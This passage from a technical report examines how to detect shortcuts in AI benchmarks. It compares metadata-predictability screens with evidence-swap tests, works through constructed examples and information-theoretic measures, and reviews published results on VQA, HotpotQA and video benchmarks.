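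The placebo matters because a model may react to any disturbance. When Jin and colleagues trained a model only to lose confidence whenever the event disappeared, it learned to lose confidence after any edit. Shao's swap has no placebo. A text placebo would replace a passage irrelevant to the query, such as one of the eight distracting paragraphs in HotpotQA.

### Swapping only among similar items

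An unrestricted swap can produce combinations that never occur in the benchmark, such as a question about a rock band with a paragraph about a river. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same problem in tabular data, where shuffling one column can produce a row that describes a retired child. A model's predictions for such cases are unreliable because its training data contained nothing like them.

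An auditor can reduce this problem by swapping evidence only among items with the same metadata, but the test then measures only what a reader gains from the evidence beyond what the metadata reveals. Suppose a benchmark takes the evidence for most of its true claims from an encyclopedia and for most of its false claims from a gossip site. A reader could label the claims by the style of the evidence, without comparing it with the claims. An unrestricted swap mixes the styles, so this reader's accuracy falls and ΔEvi is positive. A swap within each source preserves the styles, so the reader's accuracy stays the same.

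A random shuffle works less well in small groups because an average of one item per group keeps its own evidence. If 2,000 items form 400 groups of five, a fifth of the items keep their evidence and ΔEvi shrinks by a fifth (own calculation). The rotation described earlier prevents this, except in groups of one, where there is nothing to swap.

The effect of a swap also depends on whether the two items have the same label. *SHAPE* (2022) separates same-label swaps from different-label swaps, and argues that their effects can be opposite and cancel out in the average. In the gossip example, evidence from another false claim would usually preserve the reader's answer, while evidence from a true claim would usually reverse it. The auditor already has the labels needed to report the two kinds of swap separately.

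### Permutation importance and the Perceptual Score

The swap is an old idea in statistics, now called permutation importance. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) introduced a method that combines the votes of many decision trees, along with a way to find out which inputs mattered. For each tree, Breiman took the examples the tree had not seen in training, randomly shuffled the values of one input among them, and recorded how much the error of the combined vote rose.

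One example used the votes of 435 members of the US Congress on 16 issues to predict their party. Shuffling the votes on one issue tripled the error. A random forest that used only that issue did about as well as one that used all 16.

Another example, on diabetes, shows a limit of the method. Shuffling the eighth input raised the error noticeably. But adding that input to a model that already had the second one reduced the error only from 29.7 to 29.4 percent, because the two carried some of the same information. If shuffling an input raises the error, the model relies on that input, but other inputs might have been able to replace it. Likewise, ΔEvi can be large even if the query alone is enough to predict the label.

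Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, extended the method to any prediction model. They define "model reliance" as the model's expected error after the swap divided by its error before, and note that a difference would work as well. They average over all possible pairs of different items instead of using one random shuffle, so the result doesn't depend on the shuffle and no item keeps its own values. For 2,000 items this means almost four million predictions, which takes little compute for a simple formula but a lot for a language model.

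Fisher and colleagues also distinguish model reliance from "algorithm reliance", which compares a model trained with an input to another trained without it. A partial-input baseline tests algorithm reliance, while the swap measures how much worse one particular model does when its evidence is swapped. Models with similar accuracy can rely on an input to very different degrees, so they recommend reporting the range of reliance across all models that predict well. ΔEvi for a single reader is one point in that range.

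*Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) applied the swap to models that combine images, video and text. Its score is the model's accuracy minus its accuracy after shuffling one type of input across the test set, with five shuffles per item. Before any rescaling, this is the same quantity as ΔEvi. The statistic is therefore less new than it may look from Shao's paper, which cites neither *Perceptual Score* nor the work on permutation importance. Shao's pairing of the statistic with a metadata screen is more distinctive.

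On the rearranged version of VQA, the most accurate model that Gat and colleagues tested got 83.1 percent of yes/no questions right with the correct images and 82.5 percent with other images. It had evidently learned to answer these questions with almost no use of the images. On SocialIQ, a test of understanding social situations in videos, swapping the videos lowered the best model's score by only three points. A classifier given only the proposed answers scored 68.7 percent, slightly more than the 67.4 percent of the model that also had the video and the question.

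Gat and colleagues also divide the drop by the model's accuracy, because a more accurate model's score can fall further. On the standard version of VQA, swapping images lowered the accuracy of a model called LXMERT by 32.5 points and that of a weaker model, LMH, by 26.4 points. As shares of the models' original accuracies, these drops were nearly equal, at 47 and 49 percent. ΔEvi has no such correction, so it may be misleading when used to rank readers that differ in accuracy.

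### Shao's map and decision rule

Shao uses MPDS and ΔEvi to place benchmarks on a map with three regions. "Direct coupling" means a high MPDS and a ΔEvi near zero, as in a synthetic question-answering task (MPDS 1.0, ΔEvi 0). "Latent coupling" means a moderate MPDS and a ΔEvi near zero, as in the synthetic version of HotpotQA (MPDS 0.643, ΔEvi 0). The third region is for benchmarks with a clearly positive ΔEvi, whatever their MPDS, such as a synthetic trivia task with a ΔEvi of 0.808.

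Shao considers latent coupling the most important region because the metadata screen gives no strong warning there. Shao says the map isn't exhaustive. For instance, it has no region for a low MPDS with a ΔEvi near zero, which could occur if the shortcut lies in the wording of the queries rather than in a schema field.

For a new benchmark, Shao recommends specifying the metadata schema, computing MPDS, estimating ΔEvi with repeated shuffles, and then rechecking any near-zero result with stronger readers and with parts of the input removed. The first reader can be a model that needs little compute. Shao used logistic regression on word counts, with more weight on words that occur in few texts.

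The decision rule covers the last two steps. If ΔEvi is near zero for the low-compute reader, the auditor tests stronger ones. If it stays near zero, the benchmark is in a "warning region". If it is consistently positive, the auditor rejects the hypothesis that the evidence makes no difference, but only for the kind of reader tested. The rule never declares a benchmark independent of its evidence, which is sensible because it includes no equivalence test to support that conclusion.

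The rule doesn't require a stronger reader when the weaker one already gives a positive result. A positive result is enough to reject a ΔEvi of zero, but not to estimate how large the effect is. On FEVER, the weaker reader gave a ΔEvi of 0.13, and the language models that Shao ran anyway gave values about five times as large.

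## Why neither measurement determines the other

Shao's synthetic benchmark shows that MPDS and ΔEvi can disagree. A few even simpler benchmarks show why, and their arithmetic is easy because every property in them is a coin flip. Each item has three properties:

- *m* is a metadata field computed from the query, such as whether the question compares two things.
- *w* is a wording cue in the query that the auditor left out of the schema, such as whether it contains the word "ever".
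- *e* is a fact that appears only in the evidence.

In each benchmark, the label copies one of these three properties, which are independent of one another. The exception is the "redundant" benchmark, which contains only items where *m* and *e* agree, so the label matches both. The table shows the results for a very large test set (own calculations).

| Benchmark | Label | Reader uses | Acc_meta | Acc_full | Acc_shuf | MPDS | ΔEvi |
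|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | *m* | *m* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wording | *w* | *w* | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Evidence | *e* | *e* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Redundant | *m* and *e* | *e* | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Redundant | *m* and *e* | *m* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In the wording benchmark, each metadata group contains both labels equally often, so the metadata predictor is right half the time. The reader is always right without using the passages, so swapping them doesn't change its accuracy. In the evidence benchmark, the metadata predictor is also right half the time, but swapping the passages lowers the reader's accuracy to 0.5 because a swapped passage agrees with the label only half the time.

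The wording and evidence benchmarks have the same MPDS, so no cut-off on MPDS can separate them. The chance-corrected score cannot separate them either, since it is 0 for both. Adding *w* to the schema would help, because it would raise the wording benchmark's MPDS to 1. But no extra field can separate the metadata benchmark from the redundant one, because both already have an MPDS of 1.

The last two rows describe two readers with perfect scores on the same benchmark. One relies entirely on the evidence and the other ignores it. MPDS is the same for both because the reader's accuracy is the only thing about the reader that affects it.

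Real datasets show a similar mismatch. In *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023) compared how well part of an item predicts the label with how often a model's answer changes when another part is swapped for one from a different item. Models trained on the hypothesis alone beat the majority rate by 20 to 30 points on MNLI, a counterpart to SNLI with more varied texts. Partial-input models beat it by 32 to 71 points on three reading-comprehension datasets. Yet models trained on full items changed over 95 percent of their answers after swaps on the reading datasets, compared with 47 to 82 percent on MNLI. These percentages exclude items the model originally answered with "neutral" or "no answer", the answers that usually fit a swapped item.

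### What a high MPDS does limit

MPDS does limit how much accuracy the evidence can add for someone who already has the query. The argument assumes that the metadata fields can be worked out from the query, and that the metadata predictor and the full system are as accurate as their inputs allow. It has three steps (own derivation):

1. Anyone who has the query can work out the fields and give the metadata predictor's answer. The best accuracy from the query alone is therefore at least Acc_meta.
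2. The best accuracy from the query and evidence together is Acc_full.
3. The evidence adds the difference between these two best accuracies, which is at most Acc_full − Acc_meta.

Since Acc_meta equals MPDS × Acc_full, this gives

accuracy added by the evidence ≤ Acc_full × (1 − MPDS)

If a system is 90 percent accurate and its MPDS is 0.95, the evidence adds at most 4.5 points. If its MPDS is 0.6, the evidence could add between 0 and 36 points.

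A high MPDS therefore limits how much a model needs the evidence, but not how much the model uses it. In the redundant benchmark, the limit is 0 and the evidence adds nothing to the query, but one of the two readers still depends on it completely. A low MPDS does not determine how much a model needs or uses the evidence. The limit is 0.5 for both the wording and evidence benchmarks, but the evidence adds 0 in the wording benchmark and 0.5 in the evidence benchmark.

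The assumption about the full system matters more, because a poor full system can make the limit wrong, while a poor metadata predictor only makes it looser. Suppose the metadata predictor gets 75 percent right and the full system gets 78 percent. By the formula, the evidence can add at most 3 points. But if a better system could reach 95 percent, the evidence might add as much as 20.

An auditor who doesn't trust the full system can replace Acc_full with 1, the highest possible accuracy. The evidence then adds at most 1 − Acc_meta, apart from sampling error. For example, answering "yes" to every VQA question that begins with "Do you see a" scores 87 percent, so looking at the pictures can add at most 13 points on those questions.

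The evidence swap limits the same quantity in a different way. Someone with only the query could attach a random passage from another item and give both to the reader. This would score Acc_shuf on average, so the best accuracy from the query alone is at least Acc_shuf. If the reader is as accurate as possible, the evidence adds at most Acc_full − Acc_shuf, which is ΔEvi (own derivation).

Either limit on how much the evidence adds can be the tighter one. In the wording benchmark, the limit is 0.5 from MPDS and 0 from ΔEvi, so the evidence adds nothing. The evidence also adds nothing in the redundant benchmark with the reader that uses *e*, but there the two limits are swapped. This is a good reason to report both measurements, although neither limit is reliable with a weak reader.

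### Fields computed from the evidence

The limit from MPDS fails if a metadata field contains information that the query doesn't. The number of supporting facts in HotpotQA is an example, since nobody can determine it from the question alone.

Suppose the label is *e* and the number of supporting facts reveals *e*. A metadata predictor given this field and the full system both score 1, so MPDS is 1 and, by the formula, the evidence adds nothing. But the query alone gives an accuracy of only 0.5, so the evidence adds 0.5. The argument's first step fails because the field can't be worked out from the query alone.

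This could easily happen in practice. Shao labeled the reconstructed HotpotQA with a rule based on question type, answer type and the number of supporting facts, and recommends specifying the schema that the benchmark's own procedure uses. A schema with all three fields would break the condition. Answer type can break it too. A question beginning with "Is" usually shows that the answer is yes or no, but other questions leave the type unknown until someone finds the answer.

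A weaker limit holds for fields computed from the query and evidence together. The formula limits what the evidence adds for someone who already has both the query and the fields. In the example, that amount is 0, which is correct but unhelpful because the field already reveals what was in the evidence.

### Swapping within groups of equal metadata

Suppose the auditor repeats the swap on the redundant benchmark, but only exchanges passages between items with the same *m*. All items in such a group also have the same *e*, so every replacement passage supports the original label. The reader that uses *e* now keeps its accuracy of 100 percent, and its ΔEvi falls from 0.5 to 0. In the evidence benchmark, *e* still varies within each group, so ΔEvi stays at 0.5 (own calculations).

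The redundant benchmark has the same reader, which uses the passages as much as before. The restricted swap does not detect this because, as in the gossip-site example, the metadata already reveals what the reader takes from the passages.

Fisher and colleagues define a "core" version of model reliance by exchanging an input only between items that match on the other inputs. In their example, a model predicts promotions from age and wealth, which are correlated. The core version measures how much the model relies on information in wealth that age doesn't provide. They note that matching works best when the matching variables have few possible values, so it suits a small metadata schema.

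If the auditor averages over all possible pairs instead of using one shuffle, large groups get too much weight. A group of 100 items has 9,900 ordered pairs and a group of 10 has 90, so the larger group gets 110 times the weight for ten times the items (own calculation). Fisher and colleagues correct for this by weighting each pair by the inverse of its group's share of the data.

The two kinds of swap differ in how much they hold fixed. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) describes "relative feature importance", in which the analyst chooses which other inputs to hold fixed while replacing the one under study. The unrestricted swap holds none of them fixed, and the restricted swap holds *m* fixed. Holding the whole query fixed would be the most restrictive option, but it is rarely possible because few items have identical queries.

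A test that holds only *m* fixed can miss cues that the schema omits. If the builders had made *w* agree with *e* instead of *m*, a reader that used *e* would have a ΔEvi of 0.5 even after swaps within groups of equal *m*. The query would still be enough to answer every item, but through a cue the auditor had not listed.

The right swap depends on the audit's purpose. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion, 2025) makes the same point about house prices. The number of rooms and the floor area of a house carry much of the same information. An analyst should discount this overlap to find what each contributes on its own, but may not want to if the only goal is good predictions, because both are useful.

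The restricted swap is the better test of whether a benchmark's evidence matters beyond a known shortcut. It is a poor test of whether a reader ignores its evidence, because a reader that processes every passage can still get a ΔEvi of 0, so the unrestricted swap is better for that purpose.

### The difference in bits

Information theory gives a more general version of the contrast. The mutual information between two variables, written I(*a*; *b*), is the average amount by which learning one reduces uncertainty about the other, measured in bits. A fair coin flip has one bit of uncertainty. Conditional mutual information, I(*a*; *b* | *c*), is the same average reduction for someone who already knows *c*.

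Metadata predictability corresponds to I(*m*; label), and the information the evidence adds beyond the metadata corresponds to I(*e*; label | *m*). The next table gives both values, calculated for this report, for the four benchmarks and for a fifth, "combined", in which the label is "yes" exactly when *m* and *e* differ.

| Benchmark | I(*m*; label) | I(*e*; label) | I(*e*; label \| *m*) |
|---|---|---|---|
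| Metadata | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wording | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Redundant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the combined benchmark, neither the metadata nor the evidence alone predicts the label, but together they determine it. In *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024) use the same construction to show that an input can matter given the others without being informative by itself. They conclude that no single importance score can measure both properties.

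The unrestricted ΔEvi doesn't correspond to any of the three columns. In the redundant benchmark it is 0.5 or 0 depending on the reader, although the information in the data stays the same. In the combined benchmark it is 0.5 for a perfect reader, although the evidence alone carries no information about the label. As *SHAPE* points out for images and text, shuffling one part of the input breaks its connection to both the other part and the label, so the drop reflects both.

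Restricted swaps come closer to the last column but don't match it exactly. According to Ewald and colleagues, if the auditor held the whole query fixed, any real drop would show that the evidence carries information about the label beyond the query. When the auditor holds only *m* fixed, a real drop shows that the evidence carries information about the label beyond *m* if the evidence is unrelated to the rest of the query among items with the same metadata and label. This is seldom true of text, because a query and its passage are usually about the same thing.

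Accuracy is also a coarser measure than bits. In the earlier example with 95 and 55 percent "supported" labels, knowing the question type did not improve accuracy but still gave 0.17 bits of information about the label (own calculation).

### Information that a model can use

Mutual information does not measure how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted passage contains as much information as the original, but a reader without the key cannot use it. Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta (2021), in *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information*, therefore count only the information that a chosen family of models can use. They estimate it by training one model with the input and one without, then comparing the probabilities the two models assign to the correct labels.

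Their results for SNLI resemble the combined benchmark. For the language model BERT, the premise alone carried 0.00 bits about the label, the hypothesis alone 0.57 bits, and the two together 1.19 bits. These figures are averages calculated for this report from the published values for the three labels. The premise alone doesn't help predict the label because workers wrote one hypothesis per label for every premise, which was an image caption. But the premise adds about 0.62 bits when the model also has the hypothesis, which is more than the hypothesis carries alone.

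*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for measuring this kind of addition. Hewitt and colleagues studied which layers of a language model contain grammatical information, such as whether a word is a noun. The usual approach trains one simple classifier on a layer and another on a baseline, such as the identity of the word, then subtracts the baseline's score from the layer's. This penalizes a layer for lacking anything that the baseline contains. Conditional probing instead trains one classifier on the baseline and the layer together, then subtracts the score of a classifier trained on the baseline alone.

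The choice changed their findings. With the usual subtraction, RoBERTa's later layers appeared to lose information about parts of speech. Conditional probing showed that they lost mainly information already available from the word itself, and kept the rest.

An auditor can apply this to a benchmark by using the metadata or the query as the baseline and the evidence as the addition. On SNLI, with the hypothesis as the baseline, the usual subtraction gives −0.57 bits for the premise, while the conditional version gives 0.62 bits (own calculations). An auditor who already has a partial-input baseline needs only to add a model trained on full items.

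Ethayarajh and colleagues made a similar calculation for a hate-speech dataset, where 50 potentially offensive words carried 0.490 bits of information about the label. When a model already had the post's sentiment (positive, negative or neutral) as input, the words still added 0.482 bits. A sentiment field would therefore account for almost none of the information these words carry about the label.

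Conditional probing trains new models, as a partial-input baseline does, so it would give 0 in the redundant benchmark whichever of the two readers the auditor was interested in.

### Informative or decisive

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, draws a related distinction between whether a feature predicts the label and whether changing the feature would change the label. If restaurant reviewers usually praise pizza and criticize sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review. But replacing "pizza" with "sushi" in "the pizza was delicious" leaves the sentiment positive.

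The reverse is also possible. Suppose half of positive reviews and half of negative reviews use a negated verb, such as "wasn't". Then neither the verb nor the adjective alone predicts the sentiment, but changing either "was" to "wasn't" or "delicious" to "disappointing" reverses it. The combined benchmark has the same structure. Eisenstein notes that such a perfect balance would be very rare in real language, so nearly every word will predict the label to some extent.

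MPDS measures whether metadata is informative in this sense. ΔEvi is closer to a test of invariance, but it measures whether the reader's accuracy changes, while Eisenstein asks whether the correct label would change.

In the redundant benchmark, people may have assigned the labels by reading the passages, and *m* may agree with them only because the builders wrote comparison questions for one kind of passage. Changing *e* in a passage would then change the correct label. Alternatively, a rule may have assigned the labels from *m*, and the builders may have picked passages to match. Changing the passage would then have no effect on the label.

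The items could be identical in both cases, in which case every MPDS and ΔEvi would be identical too. Eisenstein argues that identifying harmful correlations requires knowledge of the domain. Here, the auditor would have to find out how the builders produced the labels.

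## Cases in which the metadata screen misses a shortcut, and the conditions behind them

The wording benchmark shows that a metadata screen can miss a shortcut, but a single coin flip hardly resembles a real dataset. Shao built three synthetic tasks that are somewhat more realistic, each modeled on a well-known question-answering dataset.

### Three synthetic tasks

One task imitates Natural Questions, a collection of Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. Its MPDS is 1.0, with or without the correction for chance, which means metadata predicts the labels as well as the full system does. Swapping the evidence changes nothing, so ΔEvi is 0. The metadata screen is enough to catch this shortcut.

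Another task imitates TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents. Its ΔEvi is 0.808, so the system scored at least 80.8 percent with the right evidence and at most 19.2 percent after the swap (own calculation). This task is a positive control for the swap.

The metadata screen misses the shortcut in one benchmark, the synthetic version of HotpotQA. Its ΔEvi is 0, as in the first task, but its MPDS is only 0.643. Shao argues that an auditor who ran only the metadata screen would find this MPDS "moderately reassuring".

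The chance-corrected score of 0.03 makes it possible to work out what the 0.643 consists of. Let *r* be the majority rate divided by the full system's accuracy. Dividing the top and bottom of the corrected formula by that accuracy gives

(0.643 − *r*) / (1 − *r*) = 0.03

so *r* is about 0.632 (own calculation). If the full system is always right, always giving the most common label scores 63.2 percent and the metadata predictor scores 64.3 percent. The metadata adds 1.1 points, and the system is another 35.7 points ahead.

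Nearly all of the MPDS therefore comes from one label being more common than the others, not from the metadata. Correcting for chance is usually an improvement, but here it makes the miss worse, because an auditor who saw the corrected score of 0.03 would be even more confident that the benchmark had no shortcut.

The system's accuracy is unchanged when the evidence is swapped (ΔEvi is 0), so its remaining lead can't come from the evidence unless lost and gained answers balanced exactly, which is unlikely. The signal is probably in the query, either in something that no metadata field records or in a combination of fields that the predictor did not use. This is an inference from the scores, because Shao does not describe the rule behind the synthetic labels. Shao says that the fields were designed by hand and that "higher-order couplings" may escape them, which fits both explanations.

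### Conditions for a miss

The simplest way to miss a shortcut is to leave the field it relies on out of the schema. Suppose 500 claims come from each of two websites, and 90 percent of the claims from the first site are true, compared with 10 percent from the second. A screen that uses the source gets 90 percent of the labels right, while one that uses only the type of claim, which is unrelated to the label here, gets 50 percent.

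A screen can also miss a shortcut when it has the right fields but uses them separately, and only their combination predicts the label. The constructed example below has 1,000 questions. A comparison question is labeled "two" if it asks for a yes or no and "one" otherwise. The rule is reversed for bridge questions.

| Question type | Yes/no questions | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 432, all "two" | 157, all "one" |
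| Bridge | 211, all "one" | 200, all "two" |

Always answering "two" gets 632 of the 1,000 questions right. Knowing only whether a question is yes/no does no better, and knowing only the question type gets 643 right. Knowing both gets all 1,000 right.

A reader that has learned the rule scores 100 percent whatever evidence it is given. If the auditor screens the fields separately and reports the better one, the MPDS is 0.643, the corrected score is 0.03 and ΔEvi is 0, the same values as in Shao's synthetic HotpotQA (own calculations). Shao's task may work quite differently, but this example shows that the published scores can arise without a cue outside the schema.

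Logistic regression can fail here even with both fields, because it adds up one weight per field. If all four groups were the same size, the best weights would be zero and the model would do no better than guessing. The lookup table from Kohavi's method finds the pattern because it stores an answer for each combination. With more fields, the auditor has to test larger combinations too. For example, if the label depends on whether an odd number of three balanced yes/no fields are "yes", any one or two of the fields predict it with 50 percent accuracy, and all three together predict it with 100 percent accuracy (own calculation).

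The groups may also be too coarse. Suppose the answer type "number" covers 100 questions about years and 100 about quantities. If 90 of the year questions have the label "one" and 90 of the quantity questions have the label "two", the labels are evenly split overall and the screen gets half of them right. Separating years from quantities raises its accuracy to 90 percent.

Object-size questions in VSI-Bench are a real example of a finer field helping. They all have the same question type, but dishwashers, for instance, hardly vary in size. Brown and colleagues trained a random forest to predict the sizes from hand-made features of these questions. It relied almost entirely on the average size of the object's category in the training data, a feature with an importance of 0.968 out of a total of 1 for all features.

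Groups that are too fine cause the opposite problem. Suppose a claim is true if it mentions a date before 1950 and false otherwise, the labels are balanced, and no date occurs twice. A table with the exact date as its field has no stored answer for any new claim, so it gets about 50 percent right. A table with "before 1950" as its field gets 100 percent. A language model can learn the cut-off from the dates, so it can use a shortcut that the exact-date table doesn't detect.

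Finally, the cue may be in the claim's wording. For example, a benchmark might have 1,000 claims, half true and half false, with the word "only" in 200 of them, 190 of which are false. Labeling those 200 claims false and the other 800 true would get 680 right, or 68 percent. A metadata screen based on each claim's topic and type could easily score 50 percent.

Adding a field for "only" would fix this example, but an auditor can't list every word in advance. *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026) illustrates the problem on six video benchmarks. A fixed rule applied to the question and answer text, with no model or training, scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. A language model given the same text and no video scored 10.8 points higher than the rule on average. Some of that lead may come from memory or general knowledge rather than patterns in the benchmark, but a simple rule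 would have missed it either way.

*An Empirical Study on the Language Modal in Visual Question Answering* (2023) splits questions about images into the opening words, which define the question type, and the rest. On the second version of the rearranged VQA dataset, several models did better when trained on only the remaining words than on complete questions. Those words carry a signal that a question-type field leaves out, but the comparison exaggerates their value because the rearrangement makes the opening words misleading.

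### What happens when the metadata changes

A missed shortcut matters most when a model has to work on data where the shortcut no longer holds. Shao tested this by changing the answer types between training and test. Performance "collapses completely" on the task modeled on Natural Questions, and it also fell on SNLI and on both the synthetic and the reconstructed HotpotQA. Shao gives no figures for these losses, so we can't tell whether performance fell more on the synthetic HotpotQA, which the screen misses, or on the task it catches.

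*Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* reports a similar change in VQA. In the rearranged dataset, no pairing of question type and answer appears in both training and test. A table that predicts answers from question type should therefore score almost zero, and its score fell from 35.1 to 8.4 percent. A model given the whole question but no image fell from 48.2 to 20.2 percent, and a basic model also given the image fell from 54.4 to 23.5 percent.

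On questions with answers other than "yes", "no" or a number, the question-type table scored only 8.9 percent on the original data, so a metadata screen would have found little wrong. Yet the accuracy of the model with the image fell by more than half, from 40.5 to 17.4 percent. Some of this loss may come from less suitable training examples, but the low screen score did not rule out a large drop in accuracy.

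Shao also changed the metadata of individual items, kept their evidence the same, and reapplied the labeling rule. In the task modeled on Natural Questions, changing the answer type changed every label in the held-out data. The effect was weaker for HotpotQA, where one label is so common that most items keep it.

This test checks the labeling rule directly and needs no reader. In the redundant benchmark, it can show whether the labels come from the metadata or merely agree with it, which MPDS and ΔEvi cannot. But the auditor must have the rule and be able to run it. If people labeled the benchmark, someone would have to judge every altered item again.

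### Why filtering can backfire

Shao tried to repair the synthetic HotpotQA by removing the largest high-risk group, items whose metadata best predicts their labels. The gap between the system's accuracy on familiar data and its accuracy on data with changed answer types then widened. Shao concludes that deleting items afterwards isn't enough once the shortcut is part of the labeling procedure.

The constructed example with 1,000 questions shows one way the screen can miss a shortcut. The comparison questions look riskiest because 73 percent of them have the label "two". Removing them leaves 411 bridge questions, 211 with one label and 200 with the other. Predicting the label from question type is now only 51 percent accurate, so the removal appears to have worked.

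But in the remaining questions, "yes/no" always means "one" and everything else means "two", so the filter has replaced a shortcut that needs two fields with a shortcut that needs only one. A reader trained on these questions can learn the simpler rule, which is wrong for every comparison question. It would then score 100 percent on bridge questions and 0 percent on comparison questions (own calculation).

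Filtering can still help if it targets the right cue. Brown and colleagues wrote separate filters for each question type in VSI-Bench, based on patterns in the answers, such as how close an object's size is to the average for its category. The filters removed 2,768 of 5,130 questions. After filtering, the score of a model they had fine-tuned on similar questions fell from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it.

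The benefit of seeing the video therefore grew from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4 on average, so the choice of questions mattered. An automated filter that removed the same number increased the benefit to between 14.1 and 14.7 points.

These filters removed individual questions, not whole metadata groups. Even so, they deleted 86 percent of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction and only 2 percent of the easy ones, so the filtered benchmark tests a different mix of skills. Brown and colleagues did not repeat their search for shortcuts on the filtered set, and they warn that pruning can create new patterns in the answers.

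### A constructed case and the search for natural ones

The main objection to Shao's argument is that the synthetic HotpotQA was built to produce the result. Shao acknowledges this and reports finding no natural benchmark with a moderate MPDS and a ΔEvi near zero.

Shao's search covered only three real datasets, too few to show that such benchmarks are rare. Even if half of all benchmarks had this problem, three chosen at random would all be free of it one time in eight (own calculation).

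Two of the three, SNLI and FEVER, also have human labels, while Shao is concerned with rule-based labels. Only the reconstructed HotpotQA has rule-based labels, and they are too skewed for a moderate MPDS. A metadata predictor that at least matches the majority rate of 96.3 percent has an MPDS of 0.963 or more, whatever the full system scores (own calculation).

Published results for other benchmarks let us look for weaker versions of the same problem. The table compares scores from question type alone, from all the text, and from the text together with the image or video. The VQA figures come from *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer* and are for the basic model described above. The VSI-Bench figures come from Brown and colleagues and are for the fine-tuned model. The last two columns are this report's own calculations.

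| Benchmark | Question type | All text | Text and image or video | MPDS | All text as share of full score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA, all questions | 35.1 | 48.2 | 54.4 | 0.65 | 0.89 |
| VQA, answers other than yes, no or a number | 8.9 | 28.8 | 40.5 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| VSI-Bench | 34.0 | 44.7 | 57.1 | 0.60 | 0.78 |

For VQA as a whole, the MPDS is almost the same as for the synthetic HotpotQA, and a model given only the text gets 89 percent of the full score. In the second row, the MPDS is low, but the text-only model still gets 71 percent. In all three rows, a screen based on question type seriously understates how much a model can achieve without the image.

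The image or video still adds between 6 and 12 points in these cases, so none is a complete miss. A model with better image processing gained more from the images. It was the strongest model in the same comparison and scored 61.0 percent on VQA, almost 13 points above the text-only model. These comparisons leave the evidence out instead of swapping it, so they don't give a ΔEvi.

*Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) covers many more benchmarks. It takes up to 300 questions from each of 115 multiple-choice video benchmarks and compares the scores of several shortcuts with that of a reference model, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which sees the video. One shortcut always chooses the most common answer position, which amounts to a very small metadata screen. In another, Claude Opus 5 sees the answer options but not the question. The paper counts a benchmark as broken if a shortcut comes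 within five points of the reference score.

Ninety-eight benchmarks passed both of these tests. When Gemini and Claude could also read the question, still without the video, 13 of the 98 failed. On four of them, the better of the two models scored higher than the reference model did with the video. These are the closest natural examples of a shortcut that only a fuller check finds.

They are still not examples of Shao's latent coupling. Song and colleagues did not swap videos between questions, and a model that can answer without the video may still change its answer when shown the wrong video. On some of the four, Claude may simply be a better model than the Gemini reference, or may remember the facts. A metadata screen that used other fields besides answer position might also have caught some of the 13.

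Such cases may be getting more common. Of the 13 benchmarks, 12 date from 2025 or 2026, and Song and colleagues suggest that language models now help write questions whose answers can be recovered from the text. But 89 of all 115 benchmarks are that recent, so chance could also explain the pattern (one-sided p of about 0.15, own calculation).

### What the Video-Oasis figure measures

In *Video-Oasis*, Lim, Shim and colleagues (2026) tested 24,416 questions from 14 video benchmarks and found that 54 percent could be solved without visual input or without temporal context (another version of the abstract gives 55 percent). These tests are much broader than a check of whether a question depends on its evidence, so the figure doesn't show that more than half of the questions can be answered without their evidence.

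Three of the six tests withhold the video frames. The models get the question alone, with a transcript of the speech, or with captions describing the video. The other three tests include frames but remove information about time. The models see only the middle frame, see all the frames in random order, or match separate frames to the possible answers. A question counts as a shortcut if, in any one test, all three models answer it correctly.

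A model that answers from a caption, a transcript or a single frame is using evidence. If it received a caption of another video, its accuracy would probably fall, so ΔEvi would be positive for many of these questions. Only the question-only test removes all the evidence, and the three models scored 33.5 to 36.2 percent on it, compared with 25.6 percent for random guessing. A question counted as a shortcut only if all three models answered it correctly, so this test flagged at most 33.5 percent of the questions (own calculation).

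Lim and colleagues also checked whether the questions they flagged need less of the video. For 2,945 questions, they gave a model the exact part of the video that contains the answer. Its accuracy rose from 35.0 to 50.8 percent on the questions that had survived the tests, but only from 78.0 to 80.8 percent on the flagged ones. The flagged questions left less room to improve, but the model also gained a smaller share of the possible improvement on them, 13 percent compared with 24 percent on the surviving questions (own calculation). The difference between the two groups is therefore probably real, though smaller than the raw figures suggest.

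The low scores from the question alone don't show how well a model could do without the video, because the models had no chance to learn the benchmarks' patterns. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, they scored between 25.0 and 31.5 percent, compared with 28.7 percent for random guessing, so this test detected almost no text shortcuts. Training on other questions from the same benchmark, however, raised the score of Brown and colleagues' text-only model by 13.6 points on questions in this format. A stronger model can also find more shortcuts. On EgoSchema, a benchmark of first-person videos, the models in *Video-Oasis* scored 29 to 35 percent without the video, while *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* reports 47.6 percent.

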